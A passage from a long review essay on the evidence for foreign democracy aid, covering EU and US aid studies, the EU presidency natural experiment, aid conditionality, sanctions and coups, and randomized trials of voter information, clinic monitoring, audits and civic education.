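Most of this work concerns American aid, which has since collapsed, so evidence on other donors has become more valuable. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026) review several recent studies in *Democracy Aid*, a policy brief for the V-Dem Institute. In one of these studies, Adea Gafuri examined EU democracy projects in 126 countries between 2002 and 2018 and found that they raised scores on the Electoral Democracy Index. Gafuri credits this partly to the political conditions and monitoring that come with EU money, so it is hard to say what the projects would do alone.

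The brief also cites several studies of who receives the money. Blanken, Wiebrecht and Gafuri found in 2025 that aid sent through civil society organizations was associated with improvements in democracy, and argued that governments find such aid harder to capture. Reicheneder and Neureiter found in 2024 that the benefit was clearest in countries recovering from conflict. Kelemen and Knutsen recommend that donors often send aid through civil society organizations, keep it steady, attach conditions and monitoring, and direct it to politically stable places. The brief's larger argument is that democracy aid serves donors' own interests through trade and peace, so the brief is partly a case for spending more.

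The advice on civil society seems to conflict with the American update, in which spending on civil society and media had no detectable effect on any outcome. Only spending on good governance did, with a modest positive effect on governance itself, on political competition and, in one model, on civil society and media. But the American update classifies aid by its purpose, while the other studies classify it by the channel that delivers it. A non-profit's programme to audit a ministry counts as governance by purpose and civil society by channel. Governance work may succeed best when the government doesn't hold the money, but these studies don't test that. Donors also choose their channels, so if they find capable local partners mainly in countries where politics is already fairly open, aid through civil society will look more effective than it is.

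The advice on stability is shakier. It relies partly on Agnes Cornell's 2013 finding that democracy aid helped under one-party regimes but not under multiparty or military ones. In 2018, Anna Lührmann and co-authors reported that aid worked only in countries where no regime had yet taken hold. A donor could use Cornell's finding to justify avoiding unsettled countries and Lührmann's to justify seeking them out.

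### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of aid. The best-known null result is by the economist Stephen Knack, who found that total aid from rich countries had no effect on Freedom House or Polity scores in about a hundred countries that had received aid since 1975. This is consistent with the 2007 article by Finkel and colleagues, which found in a single model that USAID's democracy spending had a positive effect and its other spending had no effect.

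*Does aid support democracy?* (Gisselquist, Niño-Zarazúa and Samarin, 2021), the first systematic review of this literature, has similar findings. It sorts about 90 quantitative studies by the type of aid they examined. A study with several results could count in more than one column.

| Type of aid | Studies | Positive effect | Negative effect | No effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy aid | 32 | 26 | 9 | 5 |
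| General development aid | 64 | 39 | 30 | 13 |

81% of the studies of democracy aid found a benefit, compared with 61% of the studies of development aid. These percentages don't account for the size of the effects or the quality of the studies. They also leave out some failures if journals prefer clear findings to null ones. The 32 studies aren't independent tests, because many use the same aid records and democracy indices.

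Comparing democracy aid and development aid with one method is more informative, and *Aid's impact on democracy* (Niño-Zarazúa, Horigoshi and Gisselquist, 2022) does this for 148 countries between 1995 and 2018. Its main model averages the data over five-year periods and allows past democracy to influence how much aid a country gets. The paper found that democracy aid had a small positive effect, which was stronger when the money went to civil society, free media and human rights. Development aid had a weaker link with democracy, and neither kind did measurable harm. The type of aid therefore explains much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists, although the positive result for human rights aid conflicts with the negative one from 2007.

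The same researchers also analysed gains and losses in countries' democracy scores separately, setting every fall to zero to look only at the rises, then doing the reverse. Democracy aid appeared better at supporting democratisation that was already under way than at stopping backsliding. The link between aid and democratic gains was also much weaker where the military ruled, where the legislature had little opposition or where governments left little room for dissent. The finding on backsliding is somewhat at odds with the American update, in which the effect on electoral democracy was similar during backsliding, but that estimate was too imprecise to contradict it.

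Methods explain less of the disagreement than one might expect, at least where researchers analyse the same aid and the same outcome. The 2007 estimate stayed between 0.018 and 0.031 in the main checks. How researchers scale aid matters more. In the update, democracy aid had no clear effect when the team divided it by a country's population or by the size of its economy, both common choices. The 2007 article argued that the size of the economy shouldn't matter because democracy programmes don't aim to change the economy. That is reasonable, but it is harder to justify ignoring population, which implies that $10 million should do as much in Indonesia as in Lesotho.

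The instruments common in this literature are also less credible than their popularity suggests. Gisselquist and colleagues found 46 studies that rely on instrumental variables, most often a country's population, its colonial history, and its child mortality or life expectancy. A country's former ruler could easily have shaped its courts and parties as well as the aid it receives. If so, a study that uses colonial history as an instrument will attribute some effects of colonial rule to aid. At least seven studies discuss using instruments but express doubt about finding a valid one.

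The period probably matters, but it is unclear why. The estimates for American aid fell after 2001. A 2017 study of total aid, included in the review by Gisselquist and colleagues, found a positive effect only between 1987 and 1997, when the world had one main source of aid and recipients had fewer alternatives. Sarah Bush, a political scientist, blames donors instead. As Steele and colleagues summarize her argument, American money moved away from dissidents and opposition groups and towards technical programmes that autocrats could tolerate. This would explain a decline, but it is hard to reconcile with the update, in which one of those technical categories, good governance, was the only one that clearly worked.

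Aid may instead have looked more effective in the 1990s because donors sent money to countries that were already democratizing. Many countries were becoming democracies then, often for reasons unrelated to USAID. If the statistical corrections only partly accounted for donors' choice of such countries, aid would have looked effective in that decade and weaker once fewer countries were improving, even if it did nothing in either period. The cross-country data can't rule this out, because they record only where donors chose to spend. A better test needs aid that rises or falls for reasons unrelated to the recipient, such as which country holds the EU's rotating presidency.

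## Political conditions, sanctions and aid withdrawal

Aid can change how a government behaves even if the projects it funds achieve nothing, because the government may want to keep the money. Political conditionality relies on this, but a donor that sets a condition must then decide what to do if the government ignores it.

### When a threat should work

Suppose that a leader gets a benefit B from a donor, and that meeting the donor's demand would cost the leader C. If the leader refuses, the donor carries out its threat with probability p, and another patron then replaces an amount A of what the leader lost. If a leader who complies is sure to keep the benefit, it makes sense to comply when:

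C < p × (B − A)

In an invented example, aid is worth 100 to a leader, the donor cuts it half the time when the leader refuses its conditions, and a rival patron would replace 40. Refusing then means an average loss of 30. The leader might accept a more independent election commission, which would mean a loss of 10, but not an honest election, which would mean a loss of 200 because defeat could lead to prison. No threat to cut this aid could secure the honest election, because even a certain cut with no rival patron would take away only 100. Conditions should therefore work better for winning modest concessions than for winning ones that could remove the leader from power. The benefit also has to matter to the leader personally, and a president may not much mind losing a programme that pays for rural clinics.

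The political scientist Gordon Crawford examined 29 cases from the 1990s in which Western donors restricted aid on political grounds. He concluded that the restrictions had seldom done much for reform, and blamed this more on the weakness of the donors' measures than on the strength of the governments resisting them. These cases probably make conditionality look less effective than it is. When a government gives in to a threat, the donor doesn't need to cut aid, so the most successful threats don't appear among the cases.

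Thad Dunning, another political scientist, compared aid to sub-Saharan Africa during and after the Cold War, using data from 1975 to 1997. He found a small positive link between aid and democracy, but only in the years after the Cold War. During the Cold War, a donor that punished a client risked losing it to the other side, so the client had little reason to believe a threat of punishment and some chance of finding another patron. This explanation fits the formula well, but many African governments were also opening up politically in the early 1990s for other reasons, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those reasons from the effect of more credible threats.

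Donors can also weaken a democratic condition by adding other demands. In May 2026, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, signalled that the EU would tighten aid to countries with close ties to Russia or Iran, according to Brussels Signal's *EU aid set to become a lever against partners of Russia* (2026). A government that breaks with Moscow to keep its aid might reasonably expect the EU to be more lenient about its elections.

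### EU membership

EU membership was a much larger reward than aid. It brought access to a huge market, subsidies and the right to work abroad, and no other patron could offer anything similar. The EU could also withhold membership for years while it checked a country's reforms. Romania had to set up anti-corruption agencies and make its judicial process more transparent before it could join, as Ishikawa recounts in *Reducing or Fueling* (2020).

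Even the prospect of EU membership didn't persuade every leader to reform. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks because of how Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar treated the opposition and the country's institutions. Mečiar didn't reform, but his opponents formed a government after the 1998 election, and Slovakia joined in 2004. Mečiar probably had too much to lose by complying, while rival politicians and voters who wanted to join did not. Unusually many citizens and politicians in the accession countries also wanted to be part of a democratic Europe anyway, so the EU's conditions achieved less than those countries' progress suggests.

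Once a country has joined, the EU can no longer withhold membership, and its treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member. It can suspend a government's voting rights, but only if every other member first agrees that the government has seriously breached the EU's values. Hungary and Poland, both accused of undermining their courts, each promised to block such a finding against the other.

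The EU has instead withheld money. In December 2022 it froze about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. A year later the European Commission released a separate €10.2 billion, on the grounds that Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence. The decision came a day before a summit at which Hungary could veto membership talks with Ukraine. The timing doesn't prove a deal, but a government that can block what the EU wants has good reason to doubt the EU's threats. Ukraine had no such veto when it backed down over its anti-corruption bodies in 2025, and it still needed the EU's money and the EU's consent to join.

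### The EU presidency experiment

Most countries that receive EU aid have no prospect of joining the EU. For them, the best evidence on conditional aid comes from *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (Carnegie and Marinov, 2017). The paper used the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member governments meet, to find changes in aid that were unrelated to the recipients' politics.

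Each member government holds the Council presidency for six months. In the second half of the year the Council works on the EU budget, and the government holding the presidency schedules and controls the meetings. It can steer aid towards countries it favours, which often include its former colonies. The EU fixes the order of rotation in advance, and for decades the order was alphabetical by each country's name in its own language, so the timing of France's presidency, for example, did not depend on events in Senegal.

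For example, France held the presidency in the second half of 2000. Any extra money for its former colonies would have reached them in 2001, so the researchers averaged those countries' rights and democracy scores over 2002 to 2005. They did this for budgets set between 1986 and 2005. A country with former colonies among the recipients held the presidency in 12 of those 20 years. From 2007 the EU grouped presidencies in threes with a shared programme, and neither Ishikawa nor Carnegie and Marinov treat the rotation as random after that.

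The analysis has two stages. The first estimates how much a former colony's aid rises after its former colonizer holds the presidency. It compares each former colony with itself over time, after removing changes common to all of them in a given year. Iannantuoni (2021), in *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, reran this stage with the original data and found an increase of 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 16%. As a check, Iannantuoni repeated it for presidencies in the first half of the year, which have little influence over the budget, and found no increase.

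The second stage estimates how much rights and democracy improve for a given increase in aid. The main measure of rights was the CIRI Human Empowerment Index, which scores respect for seven freedoms, such as speech and assembly, from 0 to 14. According to Ishikawa, the published estimates were gains of 1.9 points on this index and 2.0 points on the Polity scale for each log unit of aid. An increase of one log unit multiplies aid by 2.7, which is far more than any presidency delivered. A typical presidency increased aid by 0.15 log units, which implies a gain of about 0.3 points on either scale.

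Carnegie and Marinov describe these gains as short-lived once the extra aid ended. Devpolicy's *Aid, democracy and rights* (2013), which summarises an earlier version of the study, says that the gains in human rights faded first and those in democracy more slowly, with almost nothing left in the long run.

Carnegie and Marinov attribute the effect to the conditions attached to the aid, partly because of the timing. The effect's quick fading fits this explanation, since a government that behaves well to keep a payment has less reason to do so once the payment stops, whereas a better-trained court should stay better for a while. In a thesis that applied the same method to corruption, Ishikawa found only small effects, most of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ishikawa suggests that the EU had little interest in punishing corruption. That would also fit the explanation, since a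 condition that nobody enforces shouldn't change much.

When the working paper came out, a reader of the economist Chris Blattman's blog proposed a different explanation. EU officials may pay more attention to a country when its former colonizer holds the presidency, and that attention, without any aid, may lead its government to behave better for a while. Someone who appeared to be one of the researchers pointed out in reply that the presidency has passed to another country by the time the Commission allocates the money. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because officials could remain interested in the former colony after the presidency changes.

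### Does the experiment hold up?

In a preliminary paper, Iannantuoni examines whether presidencies generally bring former colonies more aid or whether a few cases produce the average. When each year is taken separately, only the French presidencies of 1989 and 2000 coincided with significantly more aid for France's former colonies, while two of the three British presidencies coincided with significantly less for Britain's. All four differences disappeared after controls for factors such as income and trade.

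These yearly results are weaker evidence against the experiment than they seem. They compare former French colonies with other countries in the same year, so they also reflect permanent differences in EU aid between the two groups, which the original analysis removes.

Iannantuoni also estimated the effect separately for 109 former colonies. In the estimates without controls, aid rose significantly for three of them (Bahrain, Kiribati and Vanuatu) and fell significantly for Namibia, and 45% of the estimates were negative. But no colonizer held the budget presidency more than three times in the period, so each country's estimate is very noisy. A real average increase of 16% could easily produce results like these.

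A bigger worry is the small number of separate events. When Britain takes the budget presidency, more than 50 countries receive the "treatment" together, so anything else that happened to former British colonies around that time could affect the result. For instance, the Commonwealth, most of whose members are former British colonies, formally committed to democracy in 1991, a year before Britain's next presidency.

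In the version with controls, the former colonies of Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, including Rwanda, influence the first stage most. Belgium's 1993 presidency shaped the aid budget for 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, when relief money would probably have risen whichever country held the presidency.

Iannantuoni then tried a broader measure of favouritism, the share of the presiding country's own aid that went to each recipient. This measure predicted EU aid more consistently and covers presidencies of countries without colonies, but it is less convincing as a natural experiment. Denmark, for example, may give a country more of its own aid because that country is becoming freer, which would reintroduce selection bias.

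The table shows the estimated gain per log unit of aid. The two re-estimates do not include controls. The Fariss scores measure protection of human rights and correct for monitors becoming stricter over time.

| Outcome | Carnegie and Marinov | Iannantuoni, colonial ties | Iannantuoni, chair's own aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIRI index, 0 to 14 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Polity, −10 to +10 | 2.0 | 2.4 (not significant) | 0.2 (not significant) |
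| Fariss scores | not used | 0.1 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) |

The finding on rights therefore holds with the original index but not with the Fariss scores. For democracy, the re-estimate with colonial ties is at least as large as the published figure but less certain, though the two analyses calculated uncertainty differently. With the broader measure, the effect on democracy nearly disappears.

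Instrumental-variable estimates also call for caution more generally. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) reanalysed 67 articles from three leading journals. In almost every case the instrumental-variable estimate was larger than the one from an ordinary regression, typically more than three times as large. According to the paper, a small flaw in an instrument can badly bias the estimate when the instrument barely changes the treatment. Suppose that attention from Brussels raised a country's rights score by 0.1 points independently of aid. Dividing those 0.1 points by the 0.15 increase in aid would add about 0.7 points to the estimate, more than a third of the published effect.

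Ahmed (2016) reached the opposite conclusion about American aid. The study used changes in party fragmentation in the US House of Representatives to isolate changes in aid, and found that aid reduced political rights in recipient countries. The results may differ because the EU attached conditions to its aid, while the United States often put its strategic interests first. But the studies also use different instruments, either of which could be flawed, so they don't show whether the conditions explain the difference.

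My reading of the presidency experiment would be too generous if it rested on the published numbers alone.

 The most defensible result is a small, temporary gain in some civil freedoms, with no firm estimate for democracy.

### Sanctions with and without aid

Africa has been the target of 58% of democracy sanctions since 1990, according to *Countering autocratization from the outside* (Corda and Cassani, 2026). Corda and Cassani studied 29 episodes of autocratization in African countries between 2000 and 2023, excluding countries that Freedom House already rated Not Free. They compared their outcome, the yearly change in the Electoral Democracy Index, with the previous year's sanctions and changes in democracy aid.

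Neither tool had a clear effect alone. The estimate for sanctions is very imprecise and is compatible with anything from a yearly improvement of about 5 points out of 100 to a deterioration of about 7.

Autocratization tended to slow or reverse when outsiders imposed sanctions and also raised democracy aid by about 65% or more in a year. In the main model, a sanctioned country whose aid rose by 65% scored about 6 points better the next year than one whose aid stayed flat. The estimated difference was about 4 points in the checks that adjusted for how sanctioned countries differ from others. Corda and Cassani argue that sanctions put pressure on the ruling group from above while aid strengthens its opponents from below.

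Malawi is their clearest example. In the early 2000s President Bakili Muluzi tried to get around the constitution's limit on presidential terms. Donors suspended payments to the government's budget and moved money to the churches, unions and human rights groups campaigning against a third term. Muluzi's attempt failed. The extra foreign money strengthened a campaign that these groups had already started.

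A gain of 4 to 6 points in a single year is suspiciously large next to the estimates for democracy aid in general, which are mostly around a point or less per $10 million a year. Reverse causation may explain part of it. The study counts election assistance as democracy aid, and donors spend more on that when a government has already agreed to hold an election. Madagascar, the other case study, received such assistance before the 2013 election that ended its post-coup transition. The statistical checks address how outsiders choose whom to sanction, but not how they choose when to raise aid. The combination also occurred in only about a dozen episodes, roughly 40% of the total.

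### Sanctions and coups

Sanctions can also make a coup more likely. A leader with less money has more trouble paying officers and keeping allies loyal, so plotters may expect a better chance of success. But people may also see sanctions as a foreign threat and rally around the government.

Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, tested this with data on 156 countries from 1972 to 2013. After 1991, sanctions imposed by the United States or European countries were associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher probability of a coup attempt in the following year. That is a large increase, since only about 3.5% of country-years in the full dataset had an attempt. For successful coups, the increase was 2.1 points. The link was stronger in autocracies, at 3.6 points for attempts, and was no longer significant when Langer left out regimes built around one person.

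The result depends on the period. Langer found no significant effect during the Cold War. Over all four decades, the estimate for coup attempts fell from 2.0 points to a statistically insignificant 0.4 after controls for democracy, human rights and conflict. Because many countries had no coups, the analysis compares countries within the same region instead of following each country over time. Governments that attract sanctions may be more fragile than their neighbours in ways the controls miss. However, Langer found no significant rise in coups in the years just before sanctions began.

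These figures cover Western sanctions for any purpose, including counterterrorism, so 1.7 points isn't an estimate for democracy sanctions alone. But sanctions on a president who has rigged an election could still encourage officers to take power, which might leave the country no more democratic than before.

### When donors leave

Donors who object to a government's conduct can cut some kinds of aid and keep or increase others. After Ethiopia's 2005 election led to violence, they sharply reduced economic aid that would have benefited the country's leaders. After Kenya's 2007 election also led to violence, they increased aid for the rule of law and for parliamentary checks on the government. Cutting aid to the treasury mainly hurts the government, whereas people trying to restrain it bear most of the harm from cuts to independent media or legal aid.

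Corda and Cassani found the worst outcomes where outsiders imposed sanctions and reduced democracy aid at the same time, with autocratization tending to continue in those countries. However, their model fits a single straight line through both increases and cuts in aid, so some of the apparent harm from cuts may come from the apparent benefit of increases. Donors may also cut aid because they expect a country to get worse. Corda and Cassani cite earlier research that links sanctions and suspended aid to worse human rights, which makes real harm more plausible.

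Sudden cuts to overall aid may also be risky. Richard Nielsen and co-authors reported in 2011 that sharp falls in aid made armed conflict more likely to break out. They argued that a government short of money has to offer potential rebels a share of future revenue, but the rebels don't trust it to keep paying once the aid returns.

The American aid cuts of 2025 could eventually provide better evidence, because they had little to do with how most recipients were governed. So far, studies have mostly counted cancelled awards, lost money and dismissed staff. In its summary of findings, the Global Democracy Coalition says the cuts weakened independent media and emboldened authoritarian regimes, but the summary doesn't measure either effect.

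The effects of the aid cuts will be hard to measure. USAID cancelled nearly all its democracy awards at once, which leaves few untouched programmes for comparison. Researchers could instead compare countries that relied heavily on American democracy aid with countries that didn't. But total US aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, so many of the same countries also lost money for health and food. Democracy scores for 2025 also cover at most eleven months after the cuts began, and a newspaper or a legal aid group can survive that long on its reserves.

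## Randomized experiments on accountability and governance

Randomized trials avoid the selection bias that affects the cross-country evidence, but nearly all of them involve voters, villages or clinics. Most test one theory about how ordinary people restrain officials.

The theory has four steps. People receive information about how an official or a public service is performing, the information is new to them, they act on it by voting differently or complaining, and the official responds by behaving better. The effect shrinks at each step. For example, if a leaflet reached 60% of voters, told half of them something new, and changed the votes of one in ten of that half, it would change 3% of all votes. Officials would still have to respond by behaving better.

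### Telling voters how politicians perform

The most careful test of the voting version of this theory is Metaketa I, a set of trials whose researchers agreed in advance on a common treatment, measures and analysis, and promised to publish whatever they found. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports results from six trials with 24,007 observations: two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. A seventh trial, on the criminal records of Indian politicians, was not completed.

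Within the two months before an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters a flyer, text message or video that compared the incumbent with other politicians. The information covered legislators' work in the National Assembly in Benin and the misuse of municipal money in Mexico. Most teams had already asked voters what they believed, so they could tell which voters would find the information good news and which would find it bad. Support for the incumbent should have risen in the first group and fallen in the second.

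Neither good news nor bad news detectably changed support for the incumbent. Good news raised it by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2), and bad news, which was expected to reduce it, raised it by 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). Turnout didn't clearly change either. The researchers then repeated the analysis in 18,886 ways to check whether other reasonable choices would have produced an effect on votes. Fewer than 1% of these analyses showed a statistically significant effect.

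The teams completed the first step of the chain by delivering the information. It should also have been new to voters, because their earlier beliefs had almost no relation to politicians' records (a correlation of 0.05). But people who received it rated politicians' honesty and effort no differently from people who hadn't. In some places voters seem not to have understood the message, while elsewhere they apparently understood it but didn't change their opinion.

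Three of the teams also presented the information in public, so that voters would know others had heard it too. Good news then produced a large gain for incumbents, though one trial accounts for most of it. Bad news still had no effect, which is discouraging for efforts to restrain bad incumbents. Dunning and colleagues also found some signs that politicians tried to undermine the spread of damaging information, notably in Mexico.

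### Monitoring clinics in Uganda

Voters can punish politicians only every few years, so other programmes encourage citizens to put pressure directly on nurses, teachers and other frontline staff. Much of the enthusiasm for this approach comes from a trial by the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson, published in 2009 as "Power to the People". J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, summarizes the trial in *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*. Local organizations held meetings around 25 rural clinics, chosen at random from 50, and handed out report cards on each clinic's performance. Residents and staff then agreed on a plan for improvement.

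The reported effects were large. Under-five mortality was a third lower around the treated clinics than around the others (97 versus 144 deaths per 1,000 births). Staff absence fell by 13 percentage points from 47%. Four years later, under-five mortality was still 23% lower, although the organizations had repeated the meetings in the meantime.

The researchers also tested the meetings without the report cards in a second trial at 25 other clinics, and found little effect. J-PAL concludes that information was essential. Residents who had seen report cards mostly chose problems that staff or patients could fix, such as absenteeism, while those who hadn't asked for money and medicines that somebody else would have to provide. J-PAL's conclusion is plausible, but with only about a dozen clinics in each group, the second trial could have missed a substantial benefit.

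In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) copied the original programme as closely as they could in a much larger trial, with 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. After 20 months, they found no effect on child deaths, other health outcomes or clinic use. The quality of care rose by 0.07 standard deviations, well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. The clearest practical gain was that treated clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs.

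In this case, the program failed at the step where citizens were supposed to act. They didn't monitor staff more closely, and staff didn't report feeling more pressure. About 100 people came to the average community meeting, but fewer than 20% of households in treated villages had heard of the meetings. Residents also had no obvious way to punish a negligent nurse. The nurse could blame the government for missing staff and supplies, often correctly.

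The small improvement in care therefore probably came from health workers reacting directly to the programme. The effect on care was nearly twice as large in places where government health officials attended the meetings. Raffler and colleagues did not assign the officials at random or plan this comparison, so it is only weak evidence that staff worry more about their superiors than about their patients.

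They compare six trials of similar programmes to explain why the two trials differ so much, and point to how many children were dying before each one began.

| Trial | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births at the start | More citizen pressure? | More use of clinics? | Better care? | Fewer child deaths? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
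| Uganda, later trial | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Unclear |
| Uganda, first trial | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The death rates are national or state figures. The entry for Uttar Pradesh is unclear because Raffler and colleagues report an effect on child deaths in their text and none in their table.

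The programmes seem to have worked better where conditions were worse. In the later Ugandan trial, child deaths also fell in the areas that had recorded any at the start. But the first trial was small, and a small trial can reach statistical significance only when it happens to find a large effect, so its published estimates were likely to be too high. I expect both explanations are partly right.

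Citizen pressure rose in only one of the five trials that measured it. In Sierra Leone fewer children died, apparently because more families went to the clinic, which had little to do with holding anyone to account.

### Village committees and grants

In community-driven development, a donor gives a village money on condition that residents elect a committee and decide together how to spend it. The donor hopes they will keep making decisions this way after the grant ends.

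Macartan Humphreys, Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra and Peter van der Windt tested this in eastern Congo, where a programme of this kind covered 1,250 villages. They later gave $1,000 to each of 457 villages, some from the programme and some not, and tracked the money. The programme villages had practised elections and open meetings for two years, but they handled the money no differently from the others. In Sierra Leone, Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel found that a similar programme improved local facilities and incomes in the short run but had no lasting effect on how villages made decisions or who took part.

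In both countries, the programme provided its grants and held its meetings but did not change who held local power. Chiefs and elders had run these villages for generations, and a committee set up to spend a grant gives them little reason to share authority afterwards.

### Audits

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared audits, which rely on an inspector, with monitoring by citizens in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and the study measured missing money as the gap between that estimate and the village's accounts.

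J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2% when villages were told that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, instead of the usual 4% chance. This happened even though many people considered the auditing agency itself corrupt. Inviting more residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had almost no effect on total missing spending. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* shows that participation reduced missing wages, which villagers notice, but not missing materials, such as gravel in a road, which they can't easily measure. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which kept them out of local officials' hands.

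Brazil has used audits on a much larger scale. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they had spent federal money. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that voters punished mayors whose audits revealed corruption before the 2004 election, especially where local radio could spread the news. With Eric Avis, they later found that a past audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. They attributed most of the reduction to mayors' fear of consequences other than losing votes, such as prosecution.

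The Brazilian team in Metaketa I also told voters what auditors had concluded about their mayor's accounts and found no significant effect on votes. Unlike a flyer, a radio report reaches everyone at once, including the mayor's rivals.

Audits backed by penalties therefore have a better record than citizen pressure, but the comparison favors audits because they were tested in a much stronger form. Olken raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, while the citizen treatment added invitations to a meeting. Each approach can also reduce the other's effect. In a 2020 reanalysis of Olken's experiment, also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista found that citizen participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. Residents may have seen no point in checking what an auditor would check. If so, Olken's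 average estimate for citizen participation understates what it can achieve without audits.

Citizens also get better results when they can impose a real penalty. Raffler and colleagues cite a trial by Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch in which Ugandan politicians worked harder after an organization circulated scorecards on their performance, but only in competitive constituencies, where they could lose.

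The auditors in Indonesia and Brazil answered to national governments that were willing to check on villages and mayors. A president who is removing limits on presidential power can dismiss the auditor or choose whom to audit, and we can't learn how to stop that from either country's results.

### Civic education by video

Other programmes try to change what citizens think about democracy. In *The impact of adult civic education programmes in developing democracies*, Finkel (2013) reviewed four evaluations of USAID programmes and found fairly lasting gains in political knowledge and participation, but much less change in tolerance, trust and support for democracy.

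A newer experiment had better luck with support. Anja Neundorf, Finkel and two colleagues, in *Promoting democracy online*, showed more than 40,000 people in 33 countries one of four short videos. One explained civil rights, one the separation of powers and one democracy's economic and social benefits, while the fourth was a placebo. An essay on the results, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Reclaiming democracy through online civic education*, gives these figures:

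| Outcome | Placebo video | Democracy videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consider it important to live in a democracy | 81% | 85% |
| Understand democracy as including liberal principles | 54% | 60% |
| Reject all types of authoritarian rule | 38% | 44% |
| Participate actively in politics | 34% | 36% |

These are respectable gains for three minutes of video. Viewers also became more willing to reject a hypothetical candidate who opposed democratic rules. The videos on rights and institutions persuaded people more than the one on economic benefits. But the effects are only known to last up to ten days, and the smallest gain was in participation, the outcome closest to action. The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements, and the sample doesn't represent the countries' populations, according to University of Glasgow slides on the project.

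It is also unclear who benefits most. Neundorf's March 2026 summary, *Online democracy education can work, new evidence shows*, published by Democracy Without Borders, reports the strongest effects among young people and the politically disengaged, but according to the study's abstract, individual differences had no consistent influence.

### Results from backsliding countries

Lwamba and colleagues examined 64 studies from 13 countries chosen with Britain's Foreign Office, including India, Turkey, Tanzania and the Philippines. About 60% of the studies were randomized. Most effects were positive, smaller than 0.10 standard deviations and statistically insignificant. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations on turnout, for example, is 5 percentage points when about half of people vote.

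They had enough comparable results to pool 19 combinations of programme and outcome, of which three were significant:

| Programme | Outcome | Pooled effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training and support for public, judicial and security bodies | Attitudes to freedom and democracy | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Voter information, education and turnout drives | Public engagement | 0.11 | 0.002 to 0.22 |
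| The same | Trust in government | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

Even if none of the programmes had any effect, about one of 19 tests would be significant by chance. The first result also depends largely on a single Indian study about access to water. The largest effect behind the second result, 0.46, came from a door-to-door campaign in Delhi and Lucknow that helped migrants get local voter cards. These migrants may already have wanted to vote, and the campaign removed an obstacle instead of trying to change their minds.

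The pooled effect of community-driven development on access to public services was 0.05, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.12. The effect became statistically significant when the reviewers dropped one outlying study.

The quality of the evidence is poor. The reviewers rated three of the 319 estimates as having a low risk of bias and 196 as having a high risk, often because the studies didn't report how many participants dropped out or whether the treatment had spilled over. Only 14% of the studies examined a programme that explicitly aimed to address backsliding.

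The DEval review mentioned earlier, Dworschak and Rauschenbach's *How to Protect Democracy Abroad?*, is a more targeted synthesis. It is meant to compare programmes for participation and civil society in democracies, in autocracies, and in countries moving from one towards the other. DEval still listed it as ongoing in November 2026.

### What the null results mean

Some of these null results are much more informative than others. Metaketa I had an 80% chance of detecting a change in about 5 votes out of 100, and its intervals make it unlikely that good news produced a gain of more than 3.2 points or bad news a loss of more than 2.8. An effect of 2 points remains possible and could decide a close election, but only if the campaign reached nearly everyone. If it reached a tenth of voters, it would move the overall result by 0.2 points. The later Ugandan trial rules out all but a tiny rise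 in citizen monitoring, whereas the trial with 25 clinics rules out very little.

A null result also applies only to the amount of the intervention that people received. Voters who get one flyer also see months of party campaigning, and most villagers don't attend a village meeting. The results still matter to donors, since flyers and meetings are what they usually fund, but a longer or more intensive programme might do better.

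Most of the trials also tracked outcomes only briefly. Researchers surveyed voters soon after a single election, and followed the clinics in the larger Ugandan trial for 20 months. If civic groups matter mainly in a crisis, as McFaul argued about Ukraine, a trial that ends before the crisis will record no benefit.

Even with perfect measurement, a trial that compares villages could not measure effects on the national institutions that decide whether a leader can seize power, because treated and untreated villages share the same supreme court, army and election commission. If a programme strengthened any of these, both groups would benefit equally and the comparison would show no difference.

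Researchers also can't estimate a project's national effect by multiplying its effect in one village by the number of villages. A government that ignores a project in 100 villages may ban it once it covers the country, which would make the national effect smaller than the sum of the local ones. But people are more willing to resist a ruler when they expect many others to join them, and a national campaign could create that expectation where scattered local projects could not. Only about 10% of the studies that Lwamba and colleagues reviewed examined a country-wide programme, so the trials provide little evidence on which of these effects is larger.

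## Experiments and natural experiments on election observers

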